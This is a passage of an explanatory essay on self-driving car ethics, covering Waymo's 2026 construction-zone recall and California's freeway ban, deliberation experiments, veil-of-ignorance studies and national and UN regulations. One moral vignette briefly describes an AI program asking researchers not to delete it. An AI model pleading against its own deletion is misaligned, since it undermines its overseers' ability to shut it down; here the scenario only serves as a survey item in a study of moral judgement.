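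NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes to its operations. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo then stopped freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles, which meant updating their software.

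Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that the recall was Waymo's sixth. Earlier recalls dealt with flooded roads, stopped school buses, and low-speed collisions with gates and utility poles.

The recall report says Waymo began to resume freeway operations on June 25, but *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo seemed to be trying to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

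On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driverless freeway driving. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers the company's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesman said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. He said this had happened again after the restrictions and corrections that followed the incidents in May.

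The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and to provide more than half a million rides a week on other roads.

Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions. If so, they would not appear in its crash figures, and a regulator who looked only at those figures would have had no reason to act until a car hit somebody. The department could act earlier because it knew that a specific fault had put construction workers in danger and that the company's attempt to fix it had failed. Koopman and Widen had named road workers as one of the groups whose risk a good average might hide.

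Waymo's supporters could object that the department didn't compare the cars with human drivers, who also drive into construction zones. When the IIHS study came out in July, Jonathan Adkins, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, warned against "overreactions caused by a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reports. The restriction could even lead to more deaths if passengers switched to human drivers who were more dangerous on freeways, but without a freeway benchmark, nobody can tell whether it would.

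But the department was reacting to more than a single video. The recall report and the department's account describe at least 16 entries into construction zones in seven months, some after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them. The restriction is also narrow, since it leaves the cars on the streets where they have a good record. According to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026), Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return to the freeways, so more miles on city streets won't be enough.

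## Can public deliberation bring people to shared rules?

Crash data can show how many cyclists a fleet injures, but not how much delay passengers should accept to protect them. Himmelreich would leave some questions like this to public deliberation, in which members of the public hear evidence, exchange reasons and give a considered judgement. Deliberation might reduce disagreement by changing people's minds. It might also give people a part in making a rule that some of them still dislike, as the legitimacy argument requires. Experiments so far suggest that discussion is better at getting people to agree on a group decision than at changing their private beliefs.

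### What happens when people talk

*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments with two live audiences, 3,288 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires and 582 at a TED conference in Vancouver. The Buenos Aires audience judged two siblings who secretly had sex, parents who smothered a crying baby to hide their family from soldiers, a couple who ended a pregnancy at 20 weeks, and researchers who deleted an AI program that had asked them not to. None of the scenarios in either city involved cars.

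Each person rated how acceptable the action was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they felt. They then formed groups of three and discussed each case for up to two minutes. If all three could agree on a rating, they wrote it down. In Buenos Aires, everyone then gave a new rating of their own.

Depending on the scenario, 34% to 56% of participants gave an initial rating of 0 or 10. Yet judging by the sample sizes in the statistical tests, the Buenos Aires groups agreed on a rating about 73% of the time. Agreement was more likely when somebody with a moderate view was confident and the people with extreme views were not. Navajas and colleagues call these moderates "confident grays", and found that the person with the middle rating had the most influence on the group's rating. But the researchers did not choose who would be confident, so something else the confident moderates had in common, such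 as being good at listening, may explain the agreement.

Discussion moved a group's average rating away from the midpoint of the scale in 41.1% of cases and towards it in 42.5%. Moves towards the midpoint averaged 1.49 points, compared with 1.11 for moves away from it.

A group can become more extreme and reach a consensus at the same time. If three people start at 0, 9 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10 and settle on 9, their average rises from 6.3 to 9. If another group starts at 0, 1 and 10 and settles on 1, both groups have reached a consensus, but their averages are further apart than before. Likewise, a country could hold hundreds of separate discussions about self-driving cars and reach agreement within each group but not nationally.

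The scale also made it easy to compromise. Three people can rate an abortion 5 out of 10 without deciding whether abortion is permissible. A group discussing how dangerous a left turn must be before cars avoid it could also settle on a number in the middle, but there is no middle number when the group must decide whether a car should hit two people in the road or one bystander on the pavement.

### Agreement that disappears

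People may agree to a group's verdict without personally accepting it, and then return to their own view. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, asked groups of four or five to judge people who had broken a moral rule to benefit the greatest number. Participants judged each case alone, then as a group, then alone again. The groups' judgements were more utilitarian than those their members made alone before and after the discussion.

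The researchers think talking in a group temporarily made it less stressful to approve of breaking a moral rule. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* gives a somewhat different explanation. Its statistical model suggests that groups give more weight to consequences than individuals do, but are no less concerned about moral norms.

A citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people who hear evidence and give a verdict, might recommend that cars minimise deaths even though many of its members privately disagree. A government would be wrong to take that recommendation as evidence of what the public believes.

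Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025), in *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, found a similar pattern when real money was at stake. Their 216 participants, mostly students, divided ten points, worth €5 in total, between themselves and an organisation for refugees. They first decided alone. They then chatted online in groups of three for up to 15 minutes and voted on a division, before deciding alone again. The table gives the average number of points they wanted to keep.

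| Participants | Alone, before | Group vote | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish people in like-minded groups | 9.0 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Selfish people in mixed groups | 8.8 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Generous people in like-minded groups | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Generous people in mixed groups | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

Even the like-minded groups did not become more extreme, which is mildly reassuring about Arvan's worry that people do so when they talk to others on their own side. But 15 minutes of anonymous chat is a poor model of years in a motorists' or cyclists' organisation. The moderation had also almost disappeared by the time people decided alone.

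These experiments are discouraging if the aim of deliberation is to change people's moral views. But if the aim is a rule that people will live with, it may be enough that they consent to it while still thinking it mistaken, as voters do when they lose an election. People may consent because they think the group has a right to decide, or merely because they don't want to argue with three strangers. Only the first reason would help to make a rule legitimate, and asking people for a second private judgement doesn't show which reason they had.

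### Longer discussions

Two minutes or even 15 may be too short. A deliberative poll surveys a representative sample of people before and after giving them balanced briefing materials, several small-group discussions and a chance to question experts. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed two large online polls run with Meta. In 2022, 6,342 people from 32 countries discussed how to govern the metaverse, a network of virtual worlds. In 2023, 1,529 people from four countries discussed generative AI. Control groups answered the same surveys without briefing or discussion.

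After the 2022 discussions, disagreement, measured by the variance of people's answers, fell on 43 of 71 questions and rose on 28. In 2023, it fell on 40 of 44 and rose on four. So people who deliberate usually converge, but on some questions they move apart.

The control groups also converged, without any discussion. Their disagreement rose on only three of the 115 questions. On the typical question in 2022, disagreement fell by 6.8% in the control group and 4.0% among those who deliberated. In 2023, the figures were 5.8% and 9.3%. Answering the same question twice seems to bring people slightly closer together, so an exercise without a control group can make discussion look more effective than it is.

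Goyal and colleagues also measured how often pairs of participants kept their order, meaning that the person who originally agreed more strongly with a proposal still did so later. On the typical question in 2022, about 62% of pairs kept their order after deliberation, compared with 65% in the control group. The difference is small, but it went in the same direction on 69 of 71 questions. This suggests that some people reconsidered their views, rather than everybody just drifting towards the average.

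Reasons may have played a part in this. At another event, where 617 people discussed political, climate and economic reforms in the United States, groups moved towards the positions their members spoke up for. The link was stronger when speakers backed their points with examples or anecdotes, but not when they introduced new ideas. The event had no control group, though, and people might have spoken up for positions they had already come to favour after reading the briefing.

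### Seeing the crash from every side

The surveys found that people tend to favour whichever side of a crash they imagine themselves on. Discussion may not correct this if all the participants are motorists, but an exercise based on Rawls's veil of ignorance might.

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested veil-of-ignorance reasoning with a car that will either kill nine people or swerve and kill one. Participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the ten, which gave them a one-in-ten chance of dying if the law made the car swerve and a nine-in-ten chance if it made the car stay on course. They then answered a policy question about such cars without being asked to imagine this. People who had done the exercise were more likely to favour saving the greater number, and the researchers' tests suggest that merely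 thinking about other people's perspectives does not explain the effect.

*Moral Decision Making* objects that the exercise tells people to answer "from a purely self-interested perspective" and gives them exact odds. Anyone who wants to survive will prefer a one-in-ten chance of dying to a nine-in-ten chance, so the exercise almost guarantees a utilitarian answer behind the veil. The later answer is more informative, because participants were then free to ignore the odds. But someone who believes that a bystander has a right not to be a target can still complain that the exercise ignored that right. The veil therefore helps to correct for self-interest, but it isn't neutral between moral theories.

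*Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno et al., 2023) compared two versions of the exercise for self-driving cars, one based on Rawls and the other on the economist John Harsanyi, who gave people equal odds of being anyone. The exercise's effect seemed to depend on the order in which participants received the information. Participants also made fewer utilitarian choices when they were personally involved.

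Another approach is to show people the situation from everybody's position without giving them odds. According to a research summary from the University of Surrey (2022), people who could see it this way were more willing to buy, ride in and spend money on cars that protect the greater number than cars that protect their passengers. In the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, people had approved of cars that protect the greater number but preferred to buy ones that protect their passengers. That gap may partly exist because people shopping for a car think mainly about sitting in it. But people's statements that they would buy such a car are weak evidence of what they would do at a dealership.

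The veil may also help people agree about age, on which the survey results were unclear. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked 414 people in one study and 1,276 in another who should get scarce ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Older participants generally opposed giving priority to the young, but favoured it when they imagined not knowing their own age.

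These changes might last longer than those in the group experiments. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, had people choose a principle for an AI assistant in a harvesting game. People who chose behind the veil were more likely to endorse their choice when they reflected on it later, according to PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*. That finding may not apply to fatal crashes, which are very different from a harvesting game.

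Self-interest explains only part of the disagreement. Mayer and colleagues describe an earlier study in which most people preferred that the car sacrifice its passenger to save a pedestrian, even when they imagined being the passenger. People who disagree for moral reasons may disagree just as much after considering the crash from everyone's position.

### Turning preferences into policy

Governments also need a way to decide which public preferences to act on. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, argue against relying on public preferences alone or on moral theory alone. Cars that did whatever the public prefers could end up enforcing popular prejudices. But policymakers who ignored the public and relied on moral theory would depend on the intuitions of a few philosophers, who can also be biased.

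Their alternative adapts reflective equilibrium, a method in which a person adjusts their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. CREP uses the public's judgements instead of one person's, and aims to produce a policy rather than a moral theory. It works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers screen the preferences. They check that the sample represents the population, that people understood the question and had time to think, and that the answers don't depend on the wording. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what they do. Fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down's syndrome, for example, but over 90% of those who get the diagnosis do.
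2. They test the remaining preferences against several moral theories. The more theories support a preference, the stronger its claim to shape policy.
3. Citizens deliberate, for instance in juries or assemblies. Policymakers then deliberate on the public's behalf, with help from people who know about ethics, law and the technology.
4. The policymakers recommend a policy, which still has to go through the ordinary democratic process.

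Savulescu and colleagues want someone to collect the decisions self-driving cars make once they are on the road and check that those decisions make ethical sense. They illustrate the method with preferences from the Moral Machine.

| Preference | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Kantian | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more lives | For | For, because anyone's chance of survival is higher | Against trading some lives for others | Strong claim to shape policy |
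| Save the young | For, because they have more life ahead | Probably for, if the age gap is large | Against | Needs more research and deliberation |
| Save women | Against | Against | Against | Rejected |

The preference for sparing women is the easiest case. Savulescu and colleagues reject it, however popular it may be, because no major theory supports it. A utilitarian who counts years of life might find a small reason for it, since women live longer on average. But the preference should probably have failed the first step, before it was tested against the theories. When Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment as an option, nearly everyone chose it, which suggests that the preference comes mostly from the wording of the question.

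The preference for the young might fail the first step too, since most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted young and old to be treated equally. If it passes, the theories disagree about it. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that the size of the age gap could matter. A car might favour a ten-year-old over an eighty-year-old but choose at random between a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old. They base this partly on *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing care for newborn babies. Respondents generally gave priority to the baby who would live longer, but tended to prefer tossing a coin when the difference was as small as 40 years against 41.

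Saving more lives has the strongest support, from two theories and most of the public. Savulescu and colleagues point out that 107 of 109 people in the same survey would send a lifeboat to five people rather than toss a coin between five and one. This is good evidence about a car that must hit one of two groups already in its path. It is much weaker evidence about a car that could save two people by driving onto the pavement and killing a bystander. Someone could send the lifeboat to the five and still think the car should stay on the road, because the rescuer doesn't kill anyone to reach them.

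Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no "ready recipe" for cases where some moral theories support a popular preference and others reject it. They say a policy based on such a preference may be legitimate but has only a qualified moral justification. Policymakers could then give more weight to the theories that better reflect the public's views. This would usually produce an answer, but it counts public opinion twice, once as the preference being tested and again as a reason to trust the theories that agree with it.

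The result also depends on which theories policymakers include. Savulescu and colleagues consider only three, for reasons of space. They leave out virtue ethics, although it had more support among philosophers in the PhilPapers survey than either deontology or consequentialism. If policymakers counted two kinds of consequentialism separately, one more theory would support saving more lives, even though nobody had found a new argument for doing so.

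CREP is still a good way to rule out bad policies, because a preference has to pass more than one test. It also helps researchers see what to ask next. For example, Savulescu and colleagues note that the Moral Machine's results don't cover whether it matters who was responsible for the risk. Contractualists may care about this, and it divided the experts whom Milford and colleagues interviewed. CREP can't settle the dispute about the bystander on the pavement, and it is only a first step, as Robinson says of deliberation in general.

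### What citizens have said about the cars

Several groups have organised public discussions about self-driving cars, but few asked whom a car should protect. On 27 January 2018, Missions Publiques and its partners held a debate with over 350 people at five places in France. The partners included Forum Vies Mobiles, a think tank supported by the national railway company. In 2019, the debates spread to 17 cities and regions in nine countries, according to Missions Publiques' *International Citizens’ Dialogue on Driverless Mobility*. Participants discussed possible futures for the technology, how much they trusted it, and what governments should do about it.

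In *Engaging citizens in driverless mobility*, Chng, Kong and colleagues analysed the answers of 945 participants from 15 cities in North America, Europe and Asia. People in every city were optimistic about the technology. They preferred to see it used in public transport, and trusted national governments most to lead its development and set standards. The more automated a vehicle was, the less they trusted it. Chng and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because organisers explain automation as a ladder of levels, which can make each step up sound more difficult and dangerous.

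POLIS's *Lille's citizens share their views on driverless mobility* (2019) reports that 60% of participants in the French city of Lille were looking forward to driverless transport, and that the local authority wanted to use participants' views in its new mobility plan. It also reports that about 69% preferred shared or collective vehicles to privately owned ones, and 70% thought individuals should control whether anyone could sell or use their personal data. Participants wanted the service to be accessible to everyone, including people with reduced mobility and people in rural areas.

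In a similar exercise by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, described in *A participatory journey about Connected and Automated Vehicles promises*, citizens tended to focus on the environment and on how people live. They wanted sustainable, accessible transport and worried about how automation would affect jobs.

These citizens did agree, across cities with different transport systems and political traditions, but mostly about what the cars are for. Somebody who wants driverless buses instead of private cars still has to decide how hard a bus should brake for a pedestrian when its own passengers are standing. Waymo's driverless taxis are also not what most of these citizens had in mind, since they are neither personal cars nor public transport.

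A much smaller British exercise shows that discussion can make people more decided without making them agree. Perry Walker of the organisation Talk Shop tried out a discussion kit on driverless cars at a conference in 2018, and describes the results in the magazine Responsible Science (2019). Beforehand, about 40% of participants were against the cars, 15% were in favour and the rest were unsure. Afterwards, half were against and 40% were in favour. Most of the undecided had picked a side, more of them in favour than against, which left the group almost evenly divided. People at a conference on responsible science are hardly typical of the public. Still, Goyal and colleagues saw something similar on a larger scale in 2022, when the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among people who deliberated.

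### The Ethical Roads workshops

The Ethical Roads project in Britain came much closer to addressing the questions of risk that divide people. In *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) set out to learn how the public wants a self-driving city bus to behave. They analysed 1,502 responses to an online survey, then held two three-hour workshops in London with 15 people in all.

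Survey respondents rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 10. Most were against letting the bus take more risks to make up lost time (average 3.4). They were divided about whether the bus should protect its passengers first in an unavoidable collision (5.2), and a quarter of them chose the midpoint. They were more supportive of emergency action to avoid a pedestrian, even at the risk of injuring passengers (7.0). Respondents didn't want the bus to break the rules of the road to avoid holding up traffic, but on the whole they did want it to break them to avoid a collision.

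Workshop participants discussed a bus that edges into oncoming traffic to get out of a jam, and another that brakes sharply for an elderly person and throws its standing passengers off balance. Reed and colleagues used the survey and the discussions to identify several "red lines" with broad support. Self-driving vehicles should improve road safety, operate within a clear legal framework, protect all road users equally, and never take risks to save time or money. They should also share data with bodies such as insurers and the police, as long as this is transparent and respects privacy.

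Some of these red lines conceal disagreement. Participants opposed taking risks to save time, but one pointed out that a bus driver had edged out of a blocked junction the day before, and that otherwise "I'd still be on the bus!" Every vehicle that pulls out into traffic takes some risk to save time, and participants differed about how much is acceptable. One expected a bus to take more risks in London than in the countryside, where traffic is less aggressive.

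Participants also disagreed about what equal protection required. Some thought the bus should give priority to pedestrians because they are more likely to be injured, while others thought it should value everyone equally. When the researchers replaced the elderly pedestrian with a dog, some wanted the bus to brake hard even if passengers got hurt. The researchers then added a moped following illegally close behind, which might crash into the bus if it stopped. One participant would rather endanger the moped's rider than the dog, because the rider was breaking the law. Another called people who behave illegally "fair game for an accident". These two gave blame more weight than the widely shared preference for saving humans before animals.

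Survey respondents and workshop participants also differed on obeying the law. The respondents tended to favour breaking a road rule to let an emergency vehicle pass. In the second workshop, most participants thought a bus should not cross a red light, even if that was the only way to let an ambulance through. The workshop was too small to show whether discussion changed people's minds, the 15 participants already differed from the survey respondents, or the red light made the danger easier to picture.

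Fifteen people can't represent a country either. Even if organisers picked them at random, a view held by one person in ten would be missing about a fifth of the time. Reed and colleagues recruited through the survey and Facebook advertisements, and nine people who accepted an invitation didn't turn up. Workshops this small are useful for discovering what people disagree about and why, but not for measuring how many people hold each view.

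### Who asks the questions, and who acts on the answers

Organisers can influence the outcome of a deliberation through their framing and choice of questions. One group at the 2018 conference complained of "leading questions" and framing too favourable to the cars. Organisers of the international debates asked about data, ownership and trust, so participants reached agreement on those subjects but little on how to distribute risk. The Moral Machine covered only unavoidable deaths. Someone who thinks a city needs fewer cars of any kind may find no way to express that view in either exercise.

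Organisers could reduce this problem by letting opponents of the cars help write the briefing materials and letting participants add questions. In the deliberative polls that Goyal and colleagues studied, participants drafted and ranked the questions for the experts, but the organisers still chose the proposals. A company that pays for a deliberation about its own product has an interest in which proposals are included.

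A shared answer may still have no effect on the law. Lille's local authority can put citizens' views into a mobility plan, but participants in every city wanted national governments to take the lead. The Missions Publiques (2019) summary of the Lille debate includes a plea to "go beyond one day of dialogue". People who give up a Saturday to discuss a technology and then hear nothing more may reasonably conclude that the organisers only wanted their approval.

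Reed and colleagues want to connect deliberation more closely to the software. They propose that local people help to write an "ethical goal function", a mathematical description of how a community wants the vehicles to behave, and that a government agency oversee the process. The workshops didn't get that far. A bus can't follow the instruction "Don't take risks to save time", because it doesn't specify how large a gap in the traffic to wait for. Reed and colleagues therefore suggest showing people simulations of vehicles in carefully controlled situations and asking which behaviour is acceptable. Participants could then disagree about whether the gap should be three seconds or five, which is easier to compromise on than a principle.

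A government could put the same kind of question about the left turn to a citizens' jury. The jury could recommend where to draw the line between junctions where cars may turn and junctions where they must go round the block. The government could commit beforehand to adopting the recommendation or explaining publicly why it hadn't. A few months later, it could ask the jurors again, in private, whether they agreed with the line and whether they would accept it as the rule. If most still accepted it, including many who would have drawn it elsewhere, the jury would have produced a rule that people can share without agreeing on what is right.

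## What rules have governments adopted without settling the ethics?

Officials and experts have written most of the rules for self-driving cars without waiting for citizens' juries. Several countries already allow the cars on public roads, although philosophers still disagree about whom a car should hit. The rules can be compared on how safe a car must be, what it must do in a crash dilemma, and who decided.

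### Germany's commission and law

Germany tried to work out the ethics first. In 2016, its transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, chaired by a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the head of the federation of consumer organisations. After about nine months, the commission (2017) published 20 ethical rules.

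Under the second rule, a government may license the cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks." The commission thought there might be a moral duty to introduce cars that prevent enough harm. But it denied that greater safety alone could justify forcing people to use them, so it would reject Sparrow and Howard's proposed ban on human driving.

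The commission said that in a crash dilemma, a car must damage property or hit an animal if this prevents injury to a person. It "strictly prohibited" any distinction between people by personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

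Those two statements seem to conflict, and the commission used the example of vaccination to reconcile them. Compulsory vaccination harms a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and it lowers everyone's risk of infection. Software that lowered every road user's risk equally could be justified in the same way. But the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. In the case of the two people in the road and the bystander on the pavement, the car would have to stay on course.

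The members did not reach "a consensus in every respect" about a car that must hit one of two groups who are both already in danger. They thought it reasonable to demand that the car kill as few people as possible, but asked for more research. The public may find such cases easier, judging by the lifeboat survey that Savulescu and colleagues cite.

The commission was also unclear about passengers. It described a car on a hillside road that must either go over a cliff or hit children playing ahead. It held that nobody can be obliged to sacrifice themselves for others, which favours the passenger. But it also held that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't, which favours the children, unless playing in the road counts as taking part in traffic.

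Germany's parliament passed a law on autonomous driving in 2021, after a Bundestag committee approved the bill with votes from the governing coalition and the opposition Free Democrats. The law allows driverless vehicles in approved areas if a human supervisor can switch them off remotely. According to *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022), each vehicle must have a system that avoids and reduces harm, gives human life "the highest priority", and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

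The law left out much of what the commission had said. Kriebitz and colleagues, who include former commission member Lütge, point out that it doesn't define personal characteristics, so it is unclear whether a car may hit a jaywalker to spare someone who is obeying the law. The law is also unclear on whether the number of people matters. Kriebitz and colleagues think it probably rules out offsetting lives, as the commission did, but want the legislature to say so. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, likewise describe the German regulation of moral dilemmas as ambiguous.

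Germany asked experts to settle the ethics of self-driving cars. They disagreed on one important case, but Germany still passed a law, worded vaguely enough for people on both sides to accept.

### The European Union

The European Commission also asked experts for advice. In their 2020 report, Bonnefon and colleagues accepted that regulators might be unable to specify exactly what a car should do in an unavoidable crash. They suggested that the car's behaviour could still be ethical if it followed from a fair distribution of risk in ordinary driving.

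Two years later, the European Commission adopted technical rules for approving driverless vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a vehicle to be free of "unreasonable risk", which it defines as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service.

Policy B from the earlier example would meet the definition on the most natural reading of "overall", because it cut total deaths. But it made cyclists less safe, which breaks the experts' fairness condition.

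When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the regulation prohibits the system from using "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans" and from subordinating the lives of people outside the vehicle to the lives of those inside. The second rule seems to prohibit the "hybrid" car that Sui's participants said they would buy, which protected its occupant first and minimised deaths only among pedestrians. It would also prohibit the egoistic setting on an ethical knob.

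Under the regulation, a car should also take road users' vulnerability into account. This could conflict with the ban on considering personal characteristics, because an elderly pedestrian is more vulnerable than a young one. Regulators could avoid the conflict by having cars consider only the type of road user, such as cyclist or pedestrian, as Evans and colleagues suggested for a stricter version of their system.

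The regulation sets some numerical limits for everyday driving, such as requiring a vehicle with standing passengers to normally keep its horizontal acceleration, including braking, to 2.4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a bus travelling at 30 km/h needs about 14.5 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the bus must brake at about 3.5 metres per second squared to avoid hitting them, and braking that hard could throw passengers off balance. Under the regulation, exceeding the limit "might be appropriate" in an emergency, depending on the risks to everyone involved. The regulation therefore leaves the manufacturer to decide how much risk to passengers is acceptable to protect a pedestrian.

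The Commission wrote these rules with the approval of a technical committee of national representatives. It also lets manufacturers using the scheme for driverless vehicles register only 1,500 of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began lifting this cap, first for automated parking at up to 30 km/h. National governments still control how driverless vehicles operate in traffic.

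### Britain and the United Nations

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to give automated vehicles a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

The Act doesn't specify what a car should do in a crash dilemma. Ministers could cover this in the principles, after consulting businesses, road users and road safety groups and putting a draft before Parliament. In June 2025, the government called for evidence on what the principles should contain, and it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. Parliament thus agreed on who should write the rules and, in general terms, on how safe the cars must be, before it knew what the rules would contain.

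The new UN rules use almost the same standard. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulation approved the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Each system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

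The forum adopted two documents because countries belong to different treaties. One is a global technical regulation, which is not binding in countries such as the United States and China until they turn it into national rules. The other is a UN Regulation for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, including Britain, Japan and EU members. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of it on 30 July. It takes effect six months after that notice unless more than a fifth of them object, so it was not yet in force in early December.

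Manufacturers will have to show that a vehicle is safe through a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. Regulators can inspect the evidence and ask for more tests. Companies must also monitor and report how the vehicles perform in service, and store driving data, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). These requirements do not specify which of two pedestrians a vehicle should protect.

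An earlier UN rule, Regulation 157, comes closer to doing so. It covers lane-keeping systems in cars whose driver must still be ready to take over. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, lists its three conditions for swerving. The swerve must be at least as safe as braking for occupants and other road users, must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's new path, and must not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake harder than it can manage.

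A self-driving car following the same rule would have to brake in its lane rather than hit the bystander on the pavement. Lawlor defends essentially this rule, and Davnall's argument about tyres supports it. Governments adopted it for ordinary technical reasons, without deciding whether a bystander has a right not to become a target.

### The United States and China

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the government does not approve them before they go on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. In 2016, the agency's voluntary guidance asked manufacturers how their cars dealt with ethical dilemmas, but the agency dropped the question the following year.

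NHTSA is now preparing new guidance. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that the agency asked in July 2026 for public comments on possible topics and will accept them for a year. The topics include safety cases, construction zones and emergency responders.

California requires permits for driverless cars. Under its 2018 rules, a company that wanted to deploy them had to certify that it had tested the cars, that it was satisfied they were safe, and that they would obey traffic law except when breaking it would make people safer. The rules did not cover crash dilemmas or set a safety benchmark based on human drivers. The state can also suspend or restrict permits. It suspended Cruise's in 2023 after one of the company's taxis dragged a pedestrian, and in November 2026 it restricted Waymo's by barring its driverless cars from freeways.

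China helped draft the UN rules, and its industry ministry developed the country's proposals with research institutes and companies. China is also preparing its own mandatory standard, which will cover both cars that still need a driver as backup and cars that don't (Xinhua, *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, 2026). By late June 2026, the draft was complete and awaiting approval (王, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, 2026). The standard will set minimum safety requirements for each level of automation, prescribe test scenarios, and require training to stop users from relying on the systems too much.

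### Similar words, different standards

| Rules | Safety standard | Crash dilemmas | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| German commission, 2017 | Less harm than human driving | No distinction by personal features; no sacrificing uninvolved people | Appointed experts |
| German law, 2021 | System must avoid and reduce harm | Human life first; no weighting by personal characteristics | Parliament |
| EU regulation, 2022 | No more overall risk than manual driving | No weighting by personal characteristics; outsiders' lives not ranked below occupants' | European Commission and national representatives |
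| British Act, 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers; safer roads overall | Left to later principles, if covered at all | Parliament, then ministers |
| UN rules, 2026 | No unreasonable risk; at least as good as a competent and careful driver | Officials have highlighted no rule | National delegations |
| United States | No unreasonable risk; no approval before sale | No federal rule | Congress and NHTSA |
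| California, 2018 | Company certifies that its cars are safe | No rule | State regulators |
| China, draft 2026 | Minimum safety level for each level of automation | Official summaries mention no rule | Industry ministry |

Most of these rules compare the cars with human drivers, but they differ on which drivers to use. The German commission's condition would allow a car that is slightly safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a careful one, whereas the British and UN standards would not. The EU uses both comparisons. It defines unreasonable risk relative to ordinary manual driving, but tells manufacturers to consider data on "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" when they set their safety targets.

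The stricter standard is also harder to measure, because nobody records how many miles careful drivers travel. Britain proposed in May 2026 that manufacturers explain how they apply the standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). They could compare the car with a model of a careful driver or assess its behaviour directly. Another draft, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, presumes that no single approach is better and lets manufacturers account for national differences.

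This leaves manufacturers a lot of freedom. Suppose one company assumes that a careful driver reacts in 0.75 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. From 50 km/h, that driver stops in about 26 metres. Another assumes 1.5 seconds and the same braking, so its driver needs about 37 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, only the first company's car has to avoid the collision to match its careful driver, yet both companies could say they met the same standard.

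The rules are more alike on record-keeping. The EU regulation requires vehicles to record 17 kinds of event, including collisions and the start of an emergency manoeuvre, and each record must identify the software version. Knowing the version would help regulators check each update separately, which Waymo's published figures don't allow. Germany's vehicle authority can demand driving data from the vehicles, and American companies must report crashes.

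Germany and the EU have put equal treatment into binding rules, but Britain's Act and the American rules do not require it in a crash dilemma. Even the German and EU rules don't give a clear answer on jaywalkers and the number of victims, where the surveys and expert interviews found real disagreement.

### Why have the rules converged?

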